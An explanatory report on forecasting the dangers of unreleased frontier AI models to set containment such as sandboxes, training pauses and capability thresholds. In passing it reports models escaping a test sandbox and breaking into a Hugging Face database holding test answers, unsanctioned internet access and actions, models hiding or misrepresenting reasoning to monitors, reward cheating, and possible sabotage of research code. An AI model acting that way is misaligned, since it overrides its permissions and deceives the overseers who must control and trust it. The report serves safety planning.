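# Forecasting the danger of future AI models before release to guide containment decisions

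## What is being decided when a model is contained before release

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before a company releases one to the public, it has to decide which computers the model runs on, whether it can reach the internet, which employees may use it, and which outsiders, if any, get access. Limits of this kind are called containment, and they can apply during training, during internal use, or at release.

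The company usually has to set these limits before it knows what the model can do, so it forecasts the abilities of a next-generation model (one that is planned, in training, or finished but unreleased) and the harm that might follow from theft, misuse or the model's own conduct. Governments make similar estimates when they consider restricting a release. These forecasts draw on test results from earlier models, trends in those results, expert judgement, and analysis of how particular abilities could lead to particular harms. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its development work partly because it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model might have reached the top level on OpenAI's own scale of hacking ability, as it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

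### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text and code through a very large neural network and adjusts the network until it predicts the next fragment well. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most other methods in AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The result is a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Staff then start using the model in their own work, and the company may later give access to a few chosen customers and then to the public. In practice these stages overlap, since developers test half-trained versions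 and use one model to help build the next.

The earliest way to contain a model is not to start training it. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next Claude model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. According to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if its safeguards fall short in January, and small-scale research continues meanwhile, according to Mynavi News (2026), *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*.

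Once training is under way, the main tool is the sandbox, a computing environment that the developer has isolated from everything else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, calls for sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse during external deployment. Under that policy, frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central control can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. Developers can also pause training, as OpenAI did in August when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. A month later, in *Towards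 safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

Developers loosen the sandbox for internal use, because a model that cannot reach other systems is not much help. OpenAI's staff can connect an internal model to the internet, the company's messaging system and its code. At that stage the company relies more on alignment and live monitoring, IT之家 reported. A developer can also restrict what the model is used for internally. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help improve the next generation. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once they have checked that it is safe to run internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, Mynavi News reported.

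A company can also release a model partially, by limiting who can use it or which abilities they can use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026). The choice is not always the company's. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit a release, and Anthropic withdrew access to two models over a Commerce Department directive, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

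A developer can relax almost any of these limits later, but tightening them is harder, and nobody can recall weights that have leaked. This is the basic argument for starting with strict limits when the forecast is uncertain. The argument against is that the delay hurts customers and researchers as well as the company.

### Forecasts, evaluations and two kinds of danger

An evaluation tests an existing model, while a forecast predicts what a model will be able to do before anyone has fully tested it. A useful forecast includes a probability. For example, "this model completed seven of ten attack exercises" is an evaluation result, and "the model we finish in March has a 60% chance of completing all ten" is a forecast.

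Forecasting a model's danger and testing for it are less separate than the definitions suggest. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 and said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When tests no longer register gains, a developer has to estimate the danger even of a finished model. Tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki expects the next round of pretraining gains to bring new abilities, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

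Both forecasts and evaluations can concern ability, which is what a model can do, or propensity, which is how often it does a harmful thing it is able to do. Suppose a model can break into other computers and does so unprompted once in 100,000 tasks. A company that runs a million tasks a day with it should expect ten break-ins a day. A second model might try on every task but lack the skill to succeed. It would do no damage, but a more skilled successor could.

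What a forecaster should focus on depends on the danger. For deliberate misuse, the model's ability and the safeguards around it matter most, because the user supplies the intent. Theft is similar, because a thief can retrain the model so that the good behavior the developer measured no longer protects anyone. For accidents inside the company, the model's propensity to misbehave matters far more, and it is hard to measure because it changes with the setting. OpenAI withdrew one internal model after it misbehaved and found that it retained instructions less reliably over long sessions, a problem that a short test could have missed. The company concluded that tests work better when they resemble the setting and length of real use, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

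### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

Early AI policy concentrated on testing before release, which makes sense for a product that nobody uses until it ships. AI companies, however, use frontier models internally before release. Axios reported that Anthropic was using Model 2 "heavily", along with its released Mythos 5, for coding, autonomous work and generating data, and had no plan to release Model 2. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of AI companies' answers about their safety practices, one company stated that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another had completed its external tests on scheming, cyber-offence and a model's awareness of its own situation before such deployment, but not all of its other external tests.

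Some of the risk in that interval comes from people. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points to insiders with access to versions that lack the public guardrails. It also describes how a model that writes research code could fudge results or steer researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to catch in work where nobody knows the right answer yet. Whether a model would have the motive and skill to do this is still largely conjecture, but the opportunity exists, since over 80% of Anthropic's internal code came from Claude by June 2026.

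A model's weights can be stolen even if the model does nothing wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic lists well-resourced states among the attackers who would want them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* concludes that a company may find a danger in its own tests, decide never to release the model, and still have made something that others can steal. For this reason, written rules have begun to cover models before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for a model at its highest danger level, regardless of release plans.

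Then there is the time it takes to build the safeguards. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment when the safeguards must be working, and it has to be at least as long as the building takes. Suppose that stronger security for the weights takes six months to build and that a company finishes a new model every two months. Model A is ready today, B in month 2, C in month 4 and D in month 6. If work starts today, the security is ready just as D arrives. In general,

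models ahead = building time ÷ interval between models = 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

So today's decision is about D, which may not yet have entered pretraining. Models A, B and C must either run under the weaker security or wait. If the company instead holds off until a test of D reveals the danger, the lead time is zero and the security is ready in month 12. By then D has gone six months without it, E four months and F two. But if the company acts on the forecast and D turns out to be harmless, it will have slowed itself down for nothing.

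The division also shows that a company can decide fewer models ahead by building containment faster or by spacing its models further apart. Amodei (2026) called for the second in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he proposed slowing the growth of capabilities until risk prevention can keep up. If the interval between models in the example grew by six weeks, to about three and a half months, the company would have to decide fewer than two models ahead. Delaying only one model by six weeks would help much less.

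Competition limits how long any company will hold back a model on its own. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If a leading American company paused for the six months it needs to build its security, a domestic rival could overtake it and the nearest Chinese developers could catch up. Containing one model may therefore not keep its abilities out of the world for long.

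### From early warning to the Hugging Face incident

The idea of early warning predates these events. In May 2023 Google DeepMind published *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), which describes a framework its researchers wrote with colleagues at several universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. Under the framework, developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for its inclination to use them. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a system as highly dangerous if it had the abilities to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or its alignment failed. Testing would run throughout training and continue after release, and the results would inform decisions about whether to train a model, how to deploy it, what to report and how to secure it. Shevlane acknowledged that testing would miss some risks because they depend on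 conditions in society outside the model.

The 2023 scheme consisted mostly of evaluations and assumed that a developer could run them safely. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. The models were running without their usual guardrails, and one of them was unreleased. The public had no access to the versions involved, as Transformer noted, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

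The incident shows why containment depends on forecasting. The developer's test of how dangerous the model was let that danger out, and to choose a strong enough enclosure, the developer would have needed a fair idea of the result beforehand. OpenAI has since said that sandboxing alone cannot hold highly capable models, IT之家 reported, and it rebuilt its research systems. Even so, on 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

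### The dispute over keeping models internal

By November the question had become whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Insiders disagreed about whether the control problems could be fixed. The sources gave technical reasons for concern: reinforcement learning rewards models that find ways to cheat, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

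This testimony is serious but anonymous, and two dozen sources cannot show how widely staff at either company share the view. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article contains no response from executives to the charge about profits. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic disputed the premise. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

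Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models, so the reply serves its interests, but it is right, judging by the evidence from July. Keeping a model internal removes the large danger of misuse by outside customers, but not the dangers from theft, insiders and the model's own conduct. Those dangers may grow if staff respond by giving the model more work and wider access. The reply does not justify release, since a released model is usually still used inside the company, and public access adds the danger of outside misuse. Business Today reported that a compromise under discussion would let outsiders benefit through specific products for business, science or mathematics without opening up the full model.

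Whichever course a company takes, outsiders can check little of it. California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier AI in force when Transformer surveyed the field. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but it sets no minimum standard, and the companies' regular risk reports to the state stay private. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive level of capability. That would move the main decision from a model's release to the training of the next one, before there is a finished model to test.

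## Choosing the questions a forecast must answer

Executives and officials who decide on containment usually want to know whether the next model will be dangerous. That question is too vague to forecast because it has no date and no specific harm. Later events could not prove an answer right or wrong, and two people who both answer "probably" may expect very different things. Forecasters therefore break it into narrower questions, each with a measure, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.

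### From a vague question to a usable one

Suppose a company will begin training a model in June 2027 and has to choose between its ordinary sandbox and a more isolated cluster, which is slower to work in and takes three months to prepare. The extra isolation is worth having mainly if the model turns out to be very good at hacking. A first version of the forecast question might be whether the model will be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

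"The next model" is still too vague, since companies rename models, cancel them and build several versions from one pretraining run. The forecaster can instead write "the first frontier model that the company begins pretraining between June and August 2027". The question should also specify the strongest version the company has, with its refusals switched off and with the tools a skilled attacker would give it. Otherwise the company could settle the question by testing a version trained to refuse, which would measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability.

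A question about whether a model will be "able to break into" a network needs a number, because the phrase could mean one success in a thousand tries or success nearly every time. An outside testing body could build 20 simulated networks and keep them secret, and the forecaster could then ask how many the model will get into. A count is more useful than a yes or no because the company can see how close the model is likely to come to any threshold it sets.

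The company needs the forecast by March, because the cluster takes three months to prepare, and it needs the question settled before it gives the model more freedom. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next, and such reviews are natural deadlines for settling questions.

The settling rule names a judge and covers the awkward cases. The company might abandon the model, or the networks might leak into its training data. The forecast can also undo itself: if it is alarming enough, the company may never train the model. A conditional question deals with that. The finished version reads:

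> If the company begins pretraining a new frontier model between 1 June and 31 August 2027, how many of the 20 secret networks will its strongest version break into at least once in five attempts by 31 December 2027, with standard tools and without refusals? The outside testing body decides the answer. The question is void if the company trains no such model or the networks leak.

The company can now attach a trigger to the question, meaning a result that it agrees in advance will set off containment. It might agree to use the isolated cluster if forecasters see more than a 25% chance that the model will succeed on at least 15 networks. A question this precise can miss a model that fails on the networks but is dangerous in some other way, so the company needs several such questions.

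Events in the summer of 2026 show why it matters who judges whether a forecast came true. After the attack on Hugging Face, several safety experts thought that OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's danger scale, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. A forecast made in June that an OpenAI model would reach Critical by the end of August would have been right by the experts' judgement but one day off by OpenAI's formal rating. The experts were also judging the models in the attack, while OpenAI was judging Astra, which is another reason for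 a forecast question to name the model.

"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard of proof than "meets", so it will usually trigger containment sooner. It also becomes easier to satisfy as tests become less able to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

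### Unknowns that would change the decision

A strategic variable is an uncertain quantity whose value would change the containment decision. A model's score in a poetry contest is not one, because the company would choose the same sandbox whatever the score. Five quantities usually affect the decision.

The most obvious question is when a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company must have stronger safeguards. Suppose forecasters put the chance that a model crosses it at 10% within three months, 30% within six and 50% within nine, and the safeguards take six months to build. If work starts today, there is a 30% chance that a model will cross the threshold before they are ready. If the company waits three months to start, the chance rises to 50%. Someone given only the median estimate of nine months might think there was time to wait.

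The larger the jump in ability between generations, the less warning a test of today's model gives about later ones. If a model breaks into six of the 20 networks and each generation adds three, the threshold of 15 is three generations away. If one generation can add nine, the next model may reach it. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed for such jumps with a sixfold buffer in scale between the model it tested and the policy's own threshold. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind. It considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary.

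The danger also depends on how strong the safeguards are. If filters and monitoring stop 99 misuse attempts in 100, a tenth as many get through as when they stop 90, and the company may be able to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Tests of ability don't measure this strength, so a separate question might be how many hours a paid team of attackers will need to get past the safeguards.

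Rivals are the fourth unknown and the easiest to quantify. The fifth is how much the model speeds up AI research. If research goes twice as fast, progress expected to take nine months takes four and a half, and the company has to redo its other forecasts.

### The open-weight lag

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

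These figures limit how long one company's restraint can keep an ability away from outsiders. Provided the company holds the model until an open-weight equivalent appears,

months of protection gained = month the open-weight equivalent appears − month the company would have released.

Suppose a model is finished in month 0 and would normally go on sale in month 1. If an equivalent open-weight model appears four months after completion, containment gains three months of protection against misuse. If it appears after seven months, containment gains six. Holding the model for a full year gives no more protection against misuse than that, because attackers can switch to the open-weight model once it appears. The protection could end sooner if a rival sells a similar model with weak safeguards, and it could end immediately if a thief copies the weights.

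The real lag may be somewhat longer, for two reasons. First, a lag counted between release dates leaves out the time the closed model spent inside the company, so in the example the open-weight equivalent would appear in month 5 and containment would gain four months. Second, some competitors may rely on access to the original model. OpenAI says that some groups are trying to distill its models, which means training new models on their outputs, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Distilling is much harder if outsiders cannot use the original, so a lag observed while companies were selling their best models may understate the lag behind a model they keep to themselves. This extra time is not dependable, because competitors also make their own discoveries.

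A lead of a few months can still help defenders a great deal if they use it. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software weaknesses and working out how an attacker could use them. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and had sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Suppose that such fixes take five months to reach most computers. If attackers gain a similar ability after four months, many machines will still be exposed for another month, whereas a seven-month lag would leave two months to spare. If the forecast lag is four months, the company should give defenders access earlier, even at some risk of a leak.

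The lag limits only the protection against misuse. A model that might damage its developer's own systems is no safer to run after a competitor publishes a similar one.

All three leading companies nonetheless take their rivals into account in their rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows reviewers to consider what other public models can do, and to treat the added risk of a release as low if similar models have few safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

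Anthropic's rule depends most directly on a forecast. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay a "highly capable" model until the company has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. One condition of this promise is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A second promise to delay applies if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. The company reasons that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that companies that measure their risk against one another could all weaken their standards. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it gives anyone who wants to press ahead a reason to predict that rivals will soon catch up, so someone outside the company should make that forecast.

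### Thresholds and forecasting duties in current rules

Forecasters can look for ready-made questions in the companies' written thresholds. OpenAI has used the second version of its framework since April 2025, and in August 2026 it announced a rewrite because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still assigning the Critical rating in November. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April.

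| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Critical: with the right tools, the model finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step | No separate threshold | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical levels for "AI self-improvement" | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI research automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Use of the model has "substantially" accelerated AI progress, or it can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
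| What crossing requires | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too | A published risk analysis and planned safeguards; delay only under the conditions about rivals | Security for the weights, and a safety case before external release; for AI research, also before high-risk internal use |

Anthropic's doubling rule comes closest to a forecasting question. In the company's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without much help from AI.

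Even so, Anthropic had to revise the rule in July. Readers had raised a case where AI tools speed up research enormously but something else slows it down, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count. Forecasters who expected the same events would have answered yes if they compared the pace with a world without AI tools, and no if they compared it with the past.

The other thresholds leave more to judgement because "severe" and "substantially" have no agreed measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, calls the lower hacking threshold vague and objects that it depends on "automating" attacks, since a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' 2025 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The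 median score was 18%, the highest was Anthropic's 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores are judgements of written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises.

Companies have reasons to keep their thresholds vague. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or prove stricter than the danger warrants, and that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will be decisive. Vague thresholds are also legally attractive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company could keep the broad threshold but add a few questions with set dates and fixed rules for answering them, then replace those questions for each generation of models. This would give outsiders something to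 check while letting the questions change as the science advances.

The duty to forecast is weaker than the thresholds imply. OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 to forecast how risks would develop, so that it could gain lead time for safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of the second version described reports on capabilities and on safeguards but did not mention forecasts.

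Anthropic's 2024 policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, mostly about models it already has. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its future models with competitors'. A forecast can also count towards the automated-research threshold, because Anthropic applies the doubling rule to a pace it either observes or expects.

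Google DeepMind has built a short-range forecast into its testing. It sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the clearest duty. Companies that sign it must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law. This estimate covers only the first of the five unknowns, when a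 model will cross into a higher tier.

### Ranking questions by what their answers would change

Forecasters' time is limited, so a company needs to know which questions to ask first. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this problem in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two specialists. The eleven worriers were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, while the median worrier spent 31 hours.

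The dispute was over the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Nobody can settle that in time to act on it, so the participants looked for questions, mostly settled by 2030, whose answers would move their estimates. If p is the chance of a yes, a simple measure of a question's power is

expected movement = p × |estimate after yes − estimate now| + (1 − p) × |estimate after no − estimate now|.

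In one of the institute's illustrations, a worrier puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. On average, the answer would move the estimate by 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. The institute measured each question's value against that of an oracle that reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question worth 5 to 10% of the oracle or more, which is roughly the value of the question in the illustration.

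The best question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR (an independent testing organisation then called ARC Evals) or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could operate and sustain itself without human control. The sceptics would have become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worriers less so if it was no. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The wording was also open to dispute, because one criterion was that the system could avoid deactivation. That might mean keeping spare copies on rented servers or the much harder task of breaking into guarded data centres. Another strong question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

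Neither group's forecasts changed much during the study. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worriers who became less worried, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 appeared. Most of the gap between the groups came from differing expectations that no test before 2030 would settle, such as how long AI would take to far outstrip people and how well society would respond. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the medians do not represent opinion in the field, but the method for comparing questions does not depend on them.

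To guide containment, the method needs to select questions by whether their answers would change what a company does. People can disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe and still agree about sandboxing a model. One sceptic in the study, for example, thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The company in the earlier example will use its isolated cluster if the chance that its next model can break into 15 or more networks exceeds 25%. If the forecast is now 18%, and the company can investigate only one question before March, it might choose between two. It could find out whether its new chips will arrive in time for a full-sized training run. There is an 80% chance that they will, which would raise the forecast to 22%, and a 20% chance that they won't, which would lower it to 2%. Or it could find out whether its current model,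 given better tools, can already break into ten of the networks. There is a 10% chance that it can, which would raise the forecast to 36%, and a 90% chance that it can't, which would lower it to 16%.

Answering the question about the chips is expected to move the forecast by 6.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the question about the tools. But neither answer about the chips would take the forecast past 25%, so the company would keep using its ordinary sandbox either way. It should instead test the current model with better tools, although the answer will probably be no.

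## Extrapolating the next model's capabilities from earlier models

Once a company has a well-defined question about its next model, it needs a probability for the answer. Forecasters usually start with the record of earlier models. They look for a quantity that has changed fairly steadily from one model to the next, extrapolate it to the new model, and use that value to estimate the new model's success rate on the dangerous task.

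### From a trend to a success rate

Forecasters can extrapolate from four main quantities. The release date requires no inside knowledge and is a proxy for everything that improves with time, such as algorithms and budgets. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to the cause of the improvement. Loss is the model's average error when it predicts text, and a developer can measure it during pretraining. A general capability index combines many test results into one number.

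Training compute is a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. Most frontier developers no longer publish how much they use, and more compute does not always produce a better model. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training with a smaller model. A forecast based on compute alone would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

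Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of turning date or compute into a forecast. The two simplest link the input directly to a benchmark score. The other four go through a capability index. The forecaster first fits a straight line to the index scores of frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten:

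index = a × input + b

A second curve then links the index to success on the task:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (index − m)))

Here m is the index score at which a model succeeds half the time, and k sets how sharply success rises around that point. The S-shaped curve stays near zero while almost every problem is too hard for the model, climbs quickly in the middle, and flattens when only the hardest problems remain. Pimpale and colleagues fit this curve to all their models, including the weak ones, because they expect the same relationship to hold across the whole range.

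Forecasting through an index works because a model's abilities tend to rise together. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Willison (2026) quotes a similar point from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who says of the company's own models that the best at maths need not be the best at jokes, but that size alone explains much of the variation in performance. An index also lets forecasters estimate the trend from models that were never tested for the dangerous capability.

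Suppose a company tests its models on 20 secret simulated networks, as in the earlier example. It will isolate the next model if the chance that the model breaks into 15 or more exceeds 25%. Models with index scores of 140, 150 and 155 broke into two, five and eight networks, and an S-curve with m = 160 and k = 0.1 fits those results. The index has been rising by 15 points a year and the next model is nine months away, so its expected score is 155 + 0.75 × 15, or 166.25. At that score, the curve gives a success rate of 65%, or 13 of the 20 networks.

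The forecast of 13 networks is below the threshold, but the trigger depends on the chance of 15 or more. If the trend's past errors have a standard deviation of five index points, there is a 17% chance that the model's underlying success rate will be 75% or higher. That calculation leaves out luck, which can lead a model with a 65% success rate to break into 16 networks in one test and ten in another. When the company simulates both kinds of error, treating the networks as independent, the chance of 15 or more is about 32%, high enough to rule out the ordinary sandbox it would have kept at 17%.

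The fitted curves are also uncertain because there are few frontier models to fit them to. Pimpale and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw models at random from their dataset, allowing repeats, then refit both curves and record the forecast. They do this 10,000 times. The spread of the forecasts shows how much they depend on which models happened to be in the dataset. It doesn't account for changes in how companies train models, because every resample contains only past models.

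### How the forecasts turned out

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data while hiding the later results. Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date into four groups, and predicted each group after the first from the ones before it. For the index they tried two measures. One was the main statistical component of the models' scores on several benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

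| Input | No index | Elo rating | Combined benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

An index helped in three of the four cases, and the most accurate forecasts started from the date. An error of eight or nine points is small enough for a company that needs to know whether a model will succeed on a quarter of the exercises or on most of them. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts six months or a year ahead, which containment decisions often require.

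Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, from release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for almost every frontier model. Because results depend heavily on the software around the model, they made two kinds of forecast, one for a simple set-up and one for the best available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, with their own simple set-up, and 62% with the best public set-up known to use the same model. A containment decision should normally rely on the higher forecast, since a determined attacker will not settle for simple tools.

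In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 87% with the best tools. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it predicted 55% and 66% respectively. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which human experts score 1, it predicted a score of 0.73 with simple tools and made no forecast for the best tools.

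The software forecast came out fairly well. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solved 80% of SWE-bench Verified by OpenAI's own account, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is seven points below the high forecast and within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had expected to forecast too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They may have overshot because they set the ceiling of the curve at 100%, which is too high if a benchmark contains faulty problems. One result on one benchmark is a weak test of the method.

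Their forecasts of dates were much less precise. They expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They also expected the best set-ups to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a narrower interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The early end of such a range matters more than the late end, because a dangerous model that arrived early would come before the safeguards. If it arrived late, a cautious company would have wasted some preparation.

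### A worked example with time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. It times people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-curve of success against task length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50% time horizon. METR estimated this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model may take far less time than people to complete the same tasks.

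If horizons grow exponentially, then

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time).

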